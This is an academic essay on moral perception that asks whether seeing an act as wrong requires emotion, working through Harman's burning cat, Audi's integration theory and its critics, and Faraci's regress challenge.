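# Moral perception without emotion

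## Seeing a wrong act and seeing that it is wrong

Moral perception is perceiving that something has a moral property, such as that an act is wrong or that a way of sharing out food is unjust. Its defenders think people can sometimes learn moral facts by looking and listening, roughly as they learn that it is raining, without deriving them from principles. In *Moral Experience*, Hutton cautiously traces the idea back to Aristotle and the British moral sense theorists, and notes that analytic philosophers thought it fanciful until its revival in recent decades. Defenders now disagree over whether moral perception requires emotion. Some say that trained sight and hearing are enough. Others say that we can perceive value only through emotion, so an observer who felt nothing at a cruel act might know that it was wrong but could not perceive that it was.

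### Harman's cat

The best-known example comes from Gilbert Harman's *Ethics and Observation* (1977). You turn a corner and see some youths pour gasoline on a cat and set it on fire. Harman says you do not need to work anything out: "you can see that it is wrong".

Anyone who sees the burning sees a wrong act, even a toddler or a passing dog, because the burning is wrong whether or not anyone present notices. To see that it is wrong, you have to recognize this from the experience itself, without a step of reasoning. If you see the burning, already believe that causing pointless suffering is wrong, and conclude, perhaps in a fraction of a second, that these youths are doing wrong, you have made an inference. Only seeing that the act is wrong counts as moral perception.

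We cannot tell from the cat case alone which of these happened. Hutton concedes that it could involve a very fast inference from principles you already hold. Harman's own notion of observation allows such an inference, provided it is unconscious. He counts any opinion that results directly from perception as an observation, and he thinks all observation depends on theory. You need to know something about children, cats and gasoline to see children burning a cat, and similarly, someone with a moral outlook can observe wrongness.

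Harman went on to doubt that such observations are evidence of anything moral. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks that a proton has gone by. Harman argued that we need the proton to explain why the physicist thought so, but need only the burning and your moral sensibility to explain why you thought the burning was wrong. Whether it really is wrong seems to make no difference to what you think. McGrath (2025), in *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, reads him as accepting that there are moral experiences while denying that they provide evidence in ethics as observation does in science.

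The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* reports one realist reply, from Justin McBrayer. He argues that the connection between a belief and a moral fact only has to be non-accidental, and that seeing an act's non-moral features can provide that connection if those features fix its wrongness. This seems right, though an observer could see all the relevant features and still react to them badly. Harman's doubt does not favour either side in the dispute about emotion, because if wrongness cannot affect what you see, it is hard to see how it could affect what you feel.

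### What perception can represent

Philosophers of perception divide the properties we might see into low-level and high-level ones. Colour, shape, depth and motion are low-level. Being a pine tree, being a car, being the cause of a collision and being wrong are high-level. Everyone in the debate accepts that vision represents low-level properties, but it is an open question whether it also represents high-level ones. A forester and a city child looking at a pine tree may see the same colours and shapes and differ only in what they then think. If vision doesn't represent something as a pine tree, it would be odd for it to represent an act as wrong.

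Base properties are the non-moral features of an act that make it right or wrong. In the cat case, they include the animal's pain and the lack of any good reason for causing it. When an official gives one family less food than others in equal need, they are the smaller ration and the equal need. Moral properties supervene on base properties, which means that two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way. This does not imply that anyone who perceives the base properties also perceives the wrongness. The toddler who hears the cat scream perceives its pain, but may not perceive that causing it is wrong.

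A belief is non-inferential when its support does not come from other beliefs. If you look at the mat and a cat seems to be there, that appearance entitles you to believe a cat is there without inferring it from something else you believe. Such a belief can be false, and later information can overturn it. A quick belief can still be inferential, because a practised inference can happen too fast to notice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pekka Väyrynen explains apparent moral perception this way. On his account, when we seem to perceive the goodness of a father hugging his child, we habitually infer it from what we see and moral beliefs we already hold.

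Many defenders of moral perception also accept the matching content constraint, which says that a visual experience immediately supports a belief only if the experience itself represents what the belief states. By that standard, you cannot see that the burning is wrong unless your visual experience represents wrongness. McGrath thinks moral experience need not meet this constraint. In her example, a frustrated parent strikes a child in a parking lot. The blow looks cruel to a witness, who sees it as cruel, but the witness's vision need not represent cruelty. The moral content may first appear in the judgement "that was cruel". On McGrath's view, the witness still has not inferred anything, because a visual experience is not a belief, and a reliable unconscious process can lead from the look to the judgement. Proving that someone makes fast and accurate moral judgements on sight would therefore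 fall well short of proving that vision has moral content.

### Emotions as perceptions of value

According to the perceptual theory of emotion, an emotion presents its object as having some value, much as a visual experience presents a poppy as blue. Yip, in *Emotion as High-Level Perception*, describes the theory as holding that to be afraid of something is to perceive it as fearsome, and to be disgusted by it is to perceive it as disgusting. Döring (2007), in *Seeing What to Do*, calls emotions "affective perceptions". She holds that they can justify a judgement without inference, as sight can, and that they also move us to act. Prinz (2004), in *Gut Reactions*, gives a bodily version of the theory, in which we register our relation to things around us by feeling changes in our own bodies.

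The main argument is an analogy between emotion and perception, which Tappolet (2016) sets out at length in *Emotion and Perception*. We cannot decide to feel fear, just as we cannot decide to see snow as orange. Fear can misrepresent its object, as when someone fears a harmless spider. It can also persist despite a contrary judgement. Someone who knows that the bars will hold may still fear the tiger behind them, just as the lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who knows that they are the same length. Tappolet grants some differences. We have no sense organ for value, and we must see, hear, remember or imagine a dog before we can fear it.

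This theory allows for perceptions of value that are not emotions. A philosopher could accept that we perceive danger by fearing it and add that a trained observer can also perceive it without emotion. The stronger claim that emotion is our only perceptual access to value (the exclusivity claim) needs its own argument.

"Emotion" also needs a settled meaning. Tappolet means episodes with an object, such as fright at a dog. A typical episode includes the sight of the dog, an appraisal of it as threatening, a pounding heart, a facial expression, a feeling, a narrowing of attention and an urge to run. Felt affect is a wider category. It also includes the pains, pleasures and moods that *Affective Representation and Affective Attitudes* groups with emotions, including gloom about nothing in particular. An unfelt evaluation sorts something as good or bad without any feeling. For example, an examiner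 who fails the two-hundredth essay of the week has evaluated it but may feel nothing.

So an observer might feel a vague unease without having an emotion, or evaluate an act without feeling anything. An observer can also have an emotion while staying calm. Hume wrote of calm passions, and Tappolet gives quiet contentment over a meal with a friend as an example of an unheated emotion. Defining "emotion" broadly enough to cover every evaluation would protect the exclusivity claim but make it empty, since to perceive an act as wrong is already to evaluate it.

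### Two accounts of moral experience

Hutton uses "moral experience" for whatever mental state people base their moral beliefs on when they draw those beliefs from experience rather than inference. Perceptual intuitionism is the view that this state is a perceptual experience with moral content, so the wrongness of the burning is part of what you see and hear. Its defenders include Robert Audi, whose version joins a felt sense of wrongness to ordinary perception of the act. Emotional intuitionism is the view that the state is an emotion, so your horror is itself the experience of the burning as wrong. Hutton defends this view, chiefly by imagining familiar examples without the emotion.

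McGrath objects to the definition because a belief's subject matter does not determine what supports it. You can learn from a text message that a friend is wearing a blue shirt, but that does not make colour experience a kind of reading. Similarly, one moral belief might rest on sight and another on horror. She would reserve the term for a *privileged* kind of access, the kind that sight gives us to colour and taste gives us to salt.

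McGrath compares two women. Mary, from a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, knows everything that books can teach about colour but has never left a black-and-white room. Maria von Herbert, a real correspondent of Kant's, had studied his moral philosophy closely and wrote to him that nothing attracted her. McGrath stipulates that Maria understands what morality requires and why. Maria still seems to lack something, as Mary does, most likely the felt pull of what matters. This is a good reason to give feeling a special place in moral experience, but it doesn't establish the exclusivity claim. McGrath concludes that affect assists perceptual moral judgement but is not essential to it. Hutton's definition is still more useful for comparing the two intuitionisms, as long as we don't assume that the same kind of state must be involved every time.

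Even if emotions are perceptions, and emotional intuitionism is therefore a kind of perceptual intuitionism, Hutton argues that we can still ask whether moral experiences are emotions or non-emotional perceptions. The two answers differ about an observer with ordinary moral training who sees and hears everything the youths do to the cat but feels nothing. If the experience of wrongness is horror, this observer lacks it, whether or not horror counts as a perception, but if it belongs to trained sight and hearing, the observer may have it in full.

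### Three versions of the exclusivity claim

The exclusivity claim, that people experience value only through emotion, can be read in three ways. On the constitutive version, the experience of value is itself an emotion. On the causal version, an emotion has to produce the experience each time. On the developmental version, people can acquire the capacity for such experiences only through emotion. These versions fail under different conditions.

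Emotional intuitionism is the constitutive version applied to morality. A single moral experience without emotion would refute it, and Hutton accepts that such a case would show that the view is incorrect or at least incomplete. A critic would have to establish that the observer was not applying a rule and that the emotion was absent, not just faint. The constitutive version could also be false even if emotion accompanied every moral experience. A critic would then need to show that your horror and your perception of the wrongness are two separate states, for instance because one outlasts the other.

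Hutton defines moral experience as whatever state plays a certain part in forming beliefs. On this definition, a differently built creature might use a state other than emotion for that part, so human cases can directly support only the conclusion that *human* moral experiences are emotions. A claim about what moral experience is seems to apply to every possible perceiver, in the way that water is H2O on every planet. Extending the conclusion that far would require an argument that only an emotion could ever play that part.

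On the causal version, people can see or hear that an act is wrong, but only because emotion causes them to perceive it that way. In the sequence Hutton sketches on behalf of perceptual intuitionists, you see the flames, the sight horrifies you, and the horror makes you perceive the burning as wrong. A moral experience without emotion would refute this version too, and so would evidence that the perception comes before the horror. Evidence that the two are separate states would not refute it, since no state causes itself and the causal version therefore requires them to be separate. It is most naturally a claim about how human minds happen to work, and a perceiver with a different design might come to perceive the wrongness in some other way.

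The developmental version is much harder to refute. A judge who felt indignation for years and now feels none is not a counterexample, because the judge may have needed emotion during the training. McGrath suggests that this training may build on a basic surprise reaction, which infants of fifteen months show when something in a scene is normatively "off". Moral education may refine that reaction until it responds to the features that matter. The suggestion is plausible, but it does not show that this is the only way to learn.

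To refute the developmental version, we would need someone who perceived wrongness without ever having had the relevant emotions. Correct verdicts from such a person would not be enough, since people can learn moral rules and apply them. A genuine case would also refute the constitutive and causal versions. Like the causal version, the developmental version is a claim about human beings, so it does not cover a perceiver that acquired its abilities in some other way. But it might apply more widely. In *Value and Emotions*, Tappolet takes from David Wiggins the point that when we try to find out whether something is admirable, we have nothing more fundamental to go on than admiration. If the same were true of wrongness, then perhaps no being could come to grasp wrongness without the emotions that go with it.

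It is doubtful that the same holds for wrongness. The admirable, the shameful and the disgusting are each named after an emotion, and Tappolet notes that such values come in degrees, as emotions do. Being forbidden apparently does not come in degrees. Wrongness is similar in this respect, and no single emotion corresponds to it, since anger, guilt, horror and indignation are all candidates. An observer who perceived wrongness without emotion would be a counterexample to the general form of the exclusivity claim, at least if wrongness counts as a value. But that observer might still need disgust to perceive that something is disgusting.

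## Audi's theory of moral perception

Robert Audi's theory allows that an observer could perceive that an act is wrong while feeling no emotion, which the constitutive and causal versions of the exclusivity claim rule out. *Moral Perception* (Audi 2013) sets out the theory at book length, and *Moral Perception Defended* (Audi 2015) extends it and answers critics. Audi (2023) restates the theory and keeps its central idea, that moral perception integrates a person's moral sensibility with ordinary perception of non-moral properties. He calls this the integration theory.

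### Seeing one thing by seeing another

You see a tree by seeing its shape and the colour of its leaves, but you don't see the shape and colour by seeing anything else. Audi compares this with action. You greet a friend by raising your hand, but you don't raise your hand by doing anything else. Every action includes something basic that you just do, and every perception includes something basic that you just perceive, though what counts as basic can differ between species and perceivers.

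For human beings, colour, shape and motion are basic in this way, and Audi calls them *perceptual* properties. *Perceptible* properties are a wider class that includes whatever we can become aware of through the senses, even if we have to perceive something else to do so. On his view, injustice is perceptible but not perceptual, because we perceive it by perceiving the base properties that make something unjust.

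Our experience of perceptual properties works like a map. If you run your hands over a box in the dark, you can work out its size and shape from what you feel. If aid workers have laid out boxes of food in even rows for waiting families, you can draw the layout from what you see, but you cannot draw its justice. A sceptic may conclude that nobody sees the justice either, but Audi thinks the sceptic is treating all perception as if it were like seeing physical objects. Nobody expects hearing a lie to be like having a picture of one. This reply is fair, but it only rules out one view of what experiencing injustice is like. Cowan (2014) complains in a review of Audi's book that Audi never says precisely what non-sensory representation is.

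### The food boxes

In Audi's main example, equally needy families stand in line for food, one box per family. A worker gives a larger box to a family that is smaller than the others. An onlooker sees the injustice, and Audi's account of this perception has four parts.

The onlooker starts with ordinary perception of the base properties, such as the size of the boxes and the number of people in each family. Audi allows that some base properties may not be visible. For instance, the onlooker may know that the families are equally needy without being able to see it. Similarly, when you see a man slash the tyres of someone else's car, you see him doing wrong partly because you already know that the car isn't his.

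What the onlooker sees then produces a sense of injustice. Audi does not posit a special moral faculty. He compares the onlooker to someone who hears a melody in the wind blowing through open drainpipes. This person hears ordinary wind with ordinary ears, but a musical sensibility shapes their response to it.

To the onlooker, the injustice also seems to lie in the extra food for the smaller family. Audi likens this felt connection between the injustice and the boxes to what some philosophers have called the sense of fittingness, an impression that a response suits its situation. Giving the smaller family a larger box does not suit the situation, because equal treatment fits equal need.

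Normally, the result is a disposition to believe that the distribution is wrong *because* it gives one family more than another with the same need. This belief would be a direct response to what the onlooker sees, not an inference from a premise, although the brain may do a lot of processing along the way.

"Integration" means that the sense of injustice and the perception of the boxes belong to one experience. Suppose a second onlooker sees the same boxes while remembering a newspaper report that this charity treats people unfairly. That onlooker has a perception and a separate moral belief, but Audi says this is not enough, because the moral element has to respond to the features that make the act unjust.

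### Moral perception without moral belief

Audi thinks that moral perception can occur without any moral belief, and even in a child who has no moral concepts. He imagines a child who is disturbed to see someone give medicine to a feverish boy but none to an equally feverish girl. The child might sense that the treatment is unfitting before being able to think of it as unjust.

Audi distinguishes three ways of seeing something *as* having a property. A very young child may see an approaching dog as dangerous, and back away, without having a concept of danger. An adult may see a hard handshake as intimidating and, in doing so, apply the concept of intimidation. And someone who says "I saw it as enthusiasm" may be reporting a belief about the handshake. Audi says moral perception requires at most what the child has with the dog. He agrees that seeing *that* someone is committing an injustice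 requires the concept of injustice, so his notion of moral perception covers more than seeing that an act is wrong.

Having the concept and a clear view of the act isn't enough for moral perception either. In one of Audi's examples, a domineering man shakes hands with a smaller man of lower status before a meeting and squeezes until the other's hand turns red. An onlooker may notice the redness but realize only later that this was intimidation. At the time, the onlooker saw a wrong act but had no sense of its wrongness. People can also make the opposite mistake, as when a passer-by takes a vigorous argument that two friends planned for bullying. The passer-by has an experience as of wrongdoing but doesn't perceive any, because we can only perceive what is there.

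### Felt unfittingness and mild affect

Moral perception involves a conscious sense of an act's moral character, and Audi says that this sense "may (but need not)" be in some way emotional. If a man deliberately spills hot tea on his wife's hand because she embarrassed him, the sense may be a kind of revulsion. If a clinic gives boys and girls unequal treatment for the same infection, the sense may be only a felt unfittingness between the deed and its context. The theory's importance for the exclusivity claim depends on this second kind of case. If felt unfittingness is just faint disapproval, then both cases involve emotion and differ only in its strength.

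In his review of the book, Antti Kauppinen says that Audi's phrase "phenomenal sense of wrongdoing" sounds a lot like a feeling, and he asks whether so-called moral perceptions might simply be emotions such as indignation. Some of Audi's later wording supports this suggestion. In the 2015 paper, he says that moral perception is not "neutral" for the perceiver and that the seeming of wrongdoing is "normally valenced", meaning that it normally has a positive or negative character. The experience of seeing a stabbing in a car park, for example, includes shock or distress.

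Audi argues in the book that emotions cannot take the place of intuitions or perceptions. According to Kauppinen, Audi's reasons are that an intuitive belief can be true or false while an emotion cannot, and that emotions move us to act while an intuition need not. For example, the intuition that an argument is valid doesn't motivate anyone. Kauppinen finds these arguments inconclusive, and he seems right. An emotion could be a way things seem to someone, and a seeming can be accurate or inaccurate without being a belief. The example about validity shows that some intuitions are not emotions, but not that moral intuitions are among them.

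Examples of unfittingness outside ethics support Audi better. A proofreader may sense that a word is misspelled before finding the wrong letter, and an editor may sense that a paragraph is in the wrong place. Few people would call these experiences emotions, and they needn't be unpleasant. So it seems possible to feel that something doesn't fit without having an emotion about it. But the moral case is more demanding. A relief worker who has watched a thousand distributions may notice an odd-sized box just as the proofreader notices the word. Yet a larger box for a much larger family would also break the pattern, and it might be exactly what fairness requires. To perceive an injustice, the worker has to sense that the share doesn't fit the *need*. It is hard to tell by introspection whether someone can do this without the slightest displeasure.

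Philosophers who discuss related experiences disagree about what those experiences must include. *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* proposes that Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes that he shouldn't, may appreciate the reasons for helping by experiencing them as pointing him towards it. This is close to Audi's felt connection, and it doesn't sound like an emotion. *Evaluative Perception as Response Dependent Representation* accepts that perception can have rich content beyond what the senses supply, as when chicken sexers tell male chicks from female ones without knowing which cues they use. But it argues that perceiving value also requires the perceiver to respond in certain ways, and it develops this account first for pain. Audi's theory would therefore need affect if the moral response has to resemble pain, but not if a readiness to object is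 enough.

Removing the affect creates a different problem. In *The Mystery of Moral Perception*, Crow (2014) argues that Audi's sense of injustice looks very much like an *a priori* intuition, an insight that comes from thought rather than the senses. Suppose you watch Jones read the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. You can "just see" that Jones doesn't know what time it is. Your insight accompanies and depends on the sight of Jones and the clock, but many philosophers would say that it comes from thought. Perhaps the onlooker at the food line has the same sort of insight about the boxes. Kauppinen similarly asks why Audi needs moral perception in addition to the moral intuitions he already accepts.

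Audi has to distinguish his unemotional cases from both weak emotions and quick thoughts, and he says too little about felt unfittingness to do both. Still, mild affect alone falls short of a typical emotion as Tappolet describes it. If the onlooker feels only faint unease, the constitutive version is false as a claim about emotion, though a similar claim about affect in general could still be true. Audi's theory allows moral perception without emotion or affect, but he doesn't give a case in which he shows that both are absent.

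Audi also says that moral perception may or may not be *caused* by emotion, which conflicts with the causal version. His theory fits the developmental version much better. He suggests that a small child who sees a babysitter's cruelty may feel fear and aversion, and that these may grow into a more discriminating distress that amounts to a sense of wrongdoing. Here emotion comes first. But he does not claim that every moral perceiver must start this way, and practice might also develop moral perception by other means.

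### Whether moral properties must cause anything

According to the causal objection to moral perception, we see things like trees because they affect our eyes, so if wrongness affects nothing, we can't see it. The objection is most pressing for non-naturalists, who hold that moral properties are real but not part of the natural world. Audi is a non-naturalist, although his theory of perception doesn't depend on non-naturalism.

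According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin McBrayer replies that the objection fails on each of three realist views. Some realists think that moral properties are like colours, and that whether a thing is brown depends on how it appears to suitable observers in good light. On that account, other properties of a brown chair cause our experience, but we still see that the chair is brown. Other realists identify moral properties with natural ones, in which case wrongness can affect us as other natural properties do. For non-naturalists, McBrayer gives the same reply about non-accidental connection that he gives to Harman.

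Audi's own reply resembles this last one. Suppose he recognizes his friend Rosaria at an airport. The colours and shapes of her face and figure cause him to recognize her, and the property of *being Rosaria* need not cause anything further. In the same way, the unequal boxes cause the onlooker's experience, and the injustice itself need not cause anything.

Kauppinen doubts that perceiving the base properties is enough for perceiving the moral property. We don't see someone's anger by looking at a brain scan, even if the anger depends on the state of their brain, and we don't see a ship by seeing its wake, even though the wake is a reliable sign of the ship. Audi often compares seeing injustice with seeing anger in a red face and a raised voice. He admits that the red face is an effect of the anger, whereas the unequal boxes make the distribution unjust, but he replies that we can know a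 thing by the causes that guarantee it as well as by its effects. That is true of knowing, but Kauppinen's examples are about perceiving. Audi could add that someone reading a scan has no felt impression of anger, while the onlooker does have one of injustice. The theory would then depend mostly on the felt sense, which is the part he explains least.

Crow is willing to suppose that an indirect link through the base properties satisfies the causal requirement, but he asks why moral perception should be *reliable*. When you touch a tomato, your experience represents a roundness that affected your hand. When you see youths burning a cat, the flames affect your eyes but the wrongness does not, so your mind has to add it, following what Crow calls a bridge-principle, which leads from non-moral features to moral ones. Someone whose mind followed the principle that torturing babies is right would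 see rightness whenever they saw a baby tortured. Causal contact with the flames explains why you are right about the flames, but not why your mind follows a true principle rather than a false one.

Crow considers two answers. One is that ordinary vision also goes beyond what reaches the eye, as when you experience a tomato as having a back. He replies that defenders of moral perception still need to explain their own bridge-principles, though he doesn't try to prove that the two cases differ. The other answer is that evolution gave us a tendency to follow true moral principles. Crow points out that this would help rationalists equally, since they could say that evolution gave us reliable moral intuitions. Moral perception would then have no advantage over the intuitions it was supposed to improve on.

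Audi says a perceiver doesn't need to believe or even grasp a bridge-principle. A child who sees a stabbing may have a basis for taking it to be wrong before having any general belief about stabbings. In the conclusion of *Moral Perception*, he adds that the step from the natural base to a moral judgement is often self-evident and sometimes has the reliability of a necessary truth. This guarantees the link between torture and wrongness, but not that the perceiver is sensitive to it. Torture would still be necessarily wrong if someone's mind represented it as right. Crow's question therefore remains open for non-naturalists, whether or not they think moral experiences are emotions.

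Audi thinks that people can agree morally because they respond to the same publicly accessible features. James Taggart (2014), in another review of the book, asks why they then disagree so much. Audi holds that disagreement threatens moral objectivity only when both sides are equally rational and thoughtful and have considered the same evidence equally carefully, which he thinks is rare. Taggart finds this close to dogmatism. He would limit the authority of moral perception to basic moral truths that any minimally competent person accepts. That restriction seems sensible, and defenders of moral perception could accept it because the burning cat case would still qualify.

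### Whether outrage can carry moral content

Jonathan Dancy raised a different problem in a symposium, replying to an earlier version of the theory in Audi (2010), *Moral perception and moral knowledge*. As Audi quotes him, Dancy wanted a state that was genuinely perceptual and had moral content. Someone watching a brutal stabbing might feel outrage. The perception represents a man, a knife and a wound, and the outrage has a certain feel. Dancy could not see how adding that feel to the perception would produce an experience that represents the stabbing as *wrong*. He thinks moral perception should be "the ordinary perception of moral objects or properties", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Phenomenology*.

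Audi first replies that the experience does, in a sense, represent wrongdoing, because it represents the properties that guarantee the act is wrong. On this view, too many experiences would have moral content. A dog can see the stabbing, but its experience doesn't represent wrongdoing in any sense that matters here.

His other reply is better. He says that the felt element is integrated with the perception, not merely added to it, and that the whole must reflect the relation between the wrongness and its grounds. An example may show what this requires. A driver who is already furious about the traffic sees the stabbing through his windscreen. He feels angry and perceives the stabbing, but he is angry about the traffic. For the anger to be integrated with the perception, it would have to be a response to the stabbing and to the features that make it wrong.

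Audi's best illustration is a toddler who becomes upset when a babysitter slaps a sibling and makes the sibling cry. The toddler is not upset in the same way by crying that is just as loud, and from just as much pain, after a stubbed toe. Distress that depends on the slap, and not simply on the pain and crying, is a plausible candidate for a sense of wrongdoing. Audi presents this as a possibility and reports no study of it. If it does happen, it is a reason to say that an experience can be about wrongdoing without picturing it. But the toddler is *distressed*, so an emotional intuitionist could use the same example. A calm onlooker would need a sense of unfittingness that distinguished the slap from the stubbed toe equally well.

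Cowan accepts that the overall experience may be moral but thinks that only part of it is perceptual. On his reading, the onlooker perceives the boxes and has a moral response that is not itself perception. He says that in the wider debate about whether we perceive high-level properties, such a theory would count as an alternative to the claim that we perceive moral ones. As a repair, he suggests that the moral response might change what the perceptual experience itself represents. This would be a case of cognitive penetration, in which states such as beliefs and emotions shape perceptual experience. Audi doesn't object to this as long as it doesn't make moral perception depend on concepts or beliefs, but he doesn't adopt it.

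Audi prefers a comparison with art. We see the delicacy of an ink drawing of a bird by seeing its lines and design, and it would be strange to insist that we see only the lines. But nobody could make the drawing less delicate without changing how it looks, whereas the food distribution could look exactly the same and the larger box might be fair, if the smaller family had received nothing the week before. This doesn't refute Audi, who never claimed that injustice is a matter of looks, but it makes his comparison with delicacy less helpful than it first appears.

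### Whether the perception is really an inference

If the justice of the boxes depends on facts that the onlooker cannot see, the onlooker may be relying on beliefs more than Audi admits. Pekka Väyrynen raised a version of this worry in a 2014 commentary on the book. According to Audi, he objected, with qualifications, that moral perception is at least tacitly inferential. In comments on an earlier draft, Väyrynen had used the example of the burning cat to argue that, by Audi's own standards, your response must depend partly on background beliefs that connect what the youths are doing with wrongness.

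As Kauppinen puts the objection, you can perceive that someone is causing pain to an innocent animal, but not that causing such pain is wrong. The judgment that it is wrong would have to come from a principle you already hold.

Audi accepts that you may need background beliefs to have moral concepts at all, and that beliefs can affect what you experience, but he denies that your moral belief must therefore be based on them. Suppose you believe Mozart used melodic inversion in some of his piano works. This may lead you to listen for it and hear an inversion you would otherwise have missed. Your evidence that it is there is still what you hear. Audi also grants that an inference can be unconscious, so his point is about what supports the belief, not how it arose.

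This distinction is right, but it doesn't settle which moral beliefs fall on which side. In one of Taggart's examples, you have read a student's paper that clearly deserves an A, and you then watch a colleague mark it B. Taggart says that on Audi's view you can see the injustice. If you had not read the paper, you would have seen only a letter on a page. Your belief about the paper appears to be part of your *reason* for thinking the mark unjust, and not just something that directed your attention, so this case looks inferential. The burning cat is a better case for Audi because you can see and hear much more of what makes the act wrong.

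Audi's main defence is that the objection would turn nearly all our perceptual beliefs into inferences. If perceiving wrongness by way of other properties means that we only infer it, then we also only infer that a shouting, red-faced man is angry. Some philosophers accept this result. Others can say that anger and wrongness differ, since shouting expresses anger in a way that an unequal box doesn't express injustice.

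Audi also holds that someone can see that an act is wrong without believing that it is. If so, the person hasn't inferred that it is wrong, because to infer something is to come to believe it. Kauppinen replies that this would show that there is a moral state short of belief, but that it could be an intuition or an emotion. Cowan points out that someone who thinks quick moral judgements are inferred can also accept that they come with a distinctive feeling. A felt sense of wrongness therefore can't show that no inference has taken place.

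The objection is hardest to answer for calm adults, whose cases would count against the exclusivity claim. A child who is upset by unequal treatment before learning any moral principles has none to infer from, and a horrified adult's horror is plainly more than a belief. A calm adult shows no such state and has had years to absorb moral principles, so a fast inference would naturally explain the adult's verdicts. To show that the calm adult perceives the wrongness, Audi would need evidence of the felt sense other than the speed and accuracy of those verdicts.

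### The conditions for moral perception

Audi does not set out his requirements in a single list, but they can be put together from his discussion. An artificial system would have to meet them as well as a human observer:

1. **The moral property is really there.** Someone who hallucinates a stabbing may have a similar experience but perceives no wrongdoing.
2. **The observer perceives base properties through the senses.** These have to be properties that make the act wrong or unjust, or reliable signs of them. Background knowledge may help the observer to recognize their significance.
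3. **The observer has a moral sensibility.** The observer must be able to respond to the moral significance of the base properties. Audi leaves open whether this ability requires moral concepts, but the observer need not apply a concept on each occasion.
4. **The moral character of the act has some appearance in consciousness.** There must be a felt sense of it, such as a sense of unfittingness. This need not be a picture of wrongness, and it need not be emotional.
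5. **The felt sense is integrated with the perception of the base properties.** It must respond to the features that make the act wrong and reflect the connection between them and its wrongness.
6. **The connection with the moral property is not accidental.** The base properties must produce the experience in a suitably reliable way, but the moral property itself need not cause anything.
7. **Any resulting moral belief rests on the perception and not on another belief.** The observer will normally be disposed to form such a belief but does not have to form one.

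## How training could change what an observer sees

For Audi, a perceiver needs a moral sensibility that responds to the features that make an act wrong, but he says little about how anyone acquires one. Suppose that in her first week, a new playground supervisor sees a boy pin a smaller boy to the grass and can't tell whether they are playing. By the end of the year she can usually tell at a glance. When children at this school are playing, they take turns being on top, and the one underneath laughs and returns to the game. When it is bullying, the same child ends up underneath every time, smiling stiffly and looking for a way out.

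Her training could have worked in at least three ways. Her beliefs about bullying may now affect how the scuffle looks to her. A year of watching may have changed her vision itself, regardless of what she believes. Or she may only have learned to look at the smaller boy's face, while a newcomer would watch the flailing legs.

Someone can recognize this pattern of behaviour without seeing that it is wrong. A practised bully looking for a victim may spot the stiff smile as quickly as the supervisor does. Philosophers call "bullying" a thick term because it both describes an act and condemns it, and they disagree about whether perceiving thick properties counts as moral perception. *A Hard Look at Moral Perception* (Faraci 2015) therefore covers only thin properties, such as being wrong. Even if the supervisor becomes very good at spotting bullies, we can still ask whether she sees wrongness.

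### Beliefs that shape the experience

*Seeing Wrongness* (Toribio, 2024) gives the usual definition of cognitive penetration. Perception is cognitively penetrable if two people could have different perceptual experiences because of their beliefs, desires or emotions, even when the same light reaches their eyes and they attend to the same things under the same conditions. A supervisor who merely looks in a better place than a newcomer doesn't meet this definition, because the two are attending to different things. Both would have to attend to the smaller boy's face, and it would have to look different to each of them.

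A simpler example comes from colour vision. Grey bananas look yellower than they are, apparently because people expect bananas to be yellow (Preston Werner, *How Naive Is Contentful Moral Perception?*, 2023). In the moral case, the supervisor's belief that it is wrong to torment someone weaker makes the scuffle look wrong to her. Robert Cowan suggested cognitive penetration as a way to repair Audi's theory, and developed the idea further in work published in 2015.

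It is unclear what the belief could add to how the scuffle looks. Toribio reports that Cowan compares moral experience with seeing a partly hidden object as whole, and with seeing that a tree is a pine. Indrek Reiland objects that both comparisons depend on a typical look. Pines look alike, but a theft, a broken promise and a shove have no look in common. This is a good objection to the idea that wrongness in general has a look. It is weaker in the supervisor's case, because bullying on her playground has a typical look, and her belief might link that look to wrongness.

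A more serious worry is that the experience could not justify the belief that produced it. Another supervisor might believe that girls should not wrestle. When she watches two girls wrestling happily, her belief makes their game look wrong to her. If she then says that she can *see* that girls shouldn't wrestle, she is offering her prejudice as evidence for itself, because the game would have looked wrong to her whether or not the belief was true.

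Phenomenal dogmatists would still give her experience some weight. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that if something seems to you to be so, that alone gives you some justification for believing it. Without restrictions, this view would let the second supervisor strengthen her prejudice by watching girls wrestle, which is hard to accept.

The circularity only prevents the first supervisor's experience from supporting her general belief that tormenting people is wrong. If she already has good reason to hold that belief, her experience may justify her in believing that *this* boy is wronging *that* one. Toribio points out that this limit is a problem for anyone who hoped to base moral knowledge on experience, since the general beliefs would then seem to need an *a priori* justification.

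Werner suggests one way a belief can help perception without corrupting the evidence. Suppose you see a yellow banana in a dark room, and your expectation that bananas are yellow makes up for the poor light. You got that expectation by seeing yellow bananas, so their colour still ultimately explains your experience. The supervisor's beliefs about stiff smiles may have a similar history, since children have told her afterwards how miserable they were. But her belief that it is *wrong* to make them miserable can't have come from their reports of misery alone. If it came from earlier perceptions of wrongness, we still have to explain what made those possible.

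### Faraci's challenge

Faraci thinks that this problem arises for every theory on which we perceive wrongness by perceiving something else. In his main example, Norm and Vera are driving when a bus cuts them off. Vera scowls, and Norm sees that she is angry. If Norm infers her anger from the scowl, he has to know that scowls indicate anger. Faraci argues that he needs the same knowledge if he *perceives* her anger. Norm can perceive it only by seeing the scowl, and he couldn't learn anything about her mood from the scowl if he had no idea that scowls and anger go together.

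Faraci argues that we perceive wrongness in the same indirect way. He replaces Harman's burning cat with a convincing fake made from an animatronic cat and holographic fire. Nobody is doing anything wrong, but an onlooker who used to see wrongness in the real burning will see it in the fake too. Faraci says the best explanation is that the onlooker's moral experience rests on an experience of non-moral features, which the fake reproduces. Similarly, if two child actors rehearsed a bullying scene on the playground, the supervisor would probably see wrongness in it.

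On Faraci's view, she must know some bridge principle that connects the stiff smile and the one-sided fight with wrongness. She might say she learned it by watching, because scenes like this one had always turned out to be wrong. But to notice that, she would have had to perceive that the earlier scenes were wrong, which would have required another bridge principle, perhaps that it is wrong to make someone miserable for fun. If she learned that one by watching too, she needed yet another. Faraci concludes that the series can end only with a principle she knows in some way other than perception.

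Some indirect perception avoids this regress. Someone who has learned to see a puddle as H2O relies on the knowledge that water is H2O, but people can acquire that knowledge separately, by using a powerful instrument to observe the molecules in samples of water. If Faraci is right, we have no separate way of observing wrongness.

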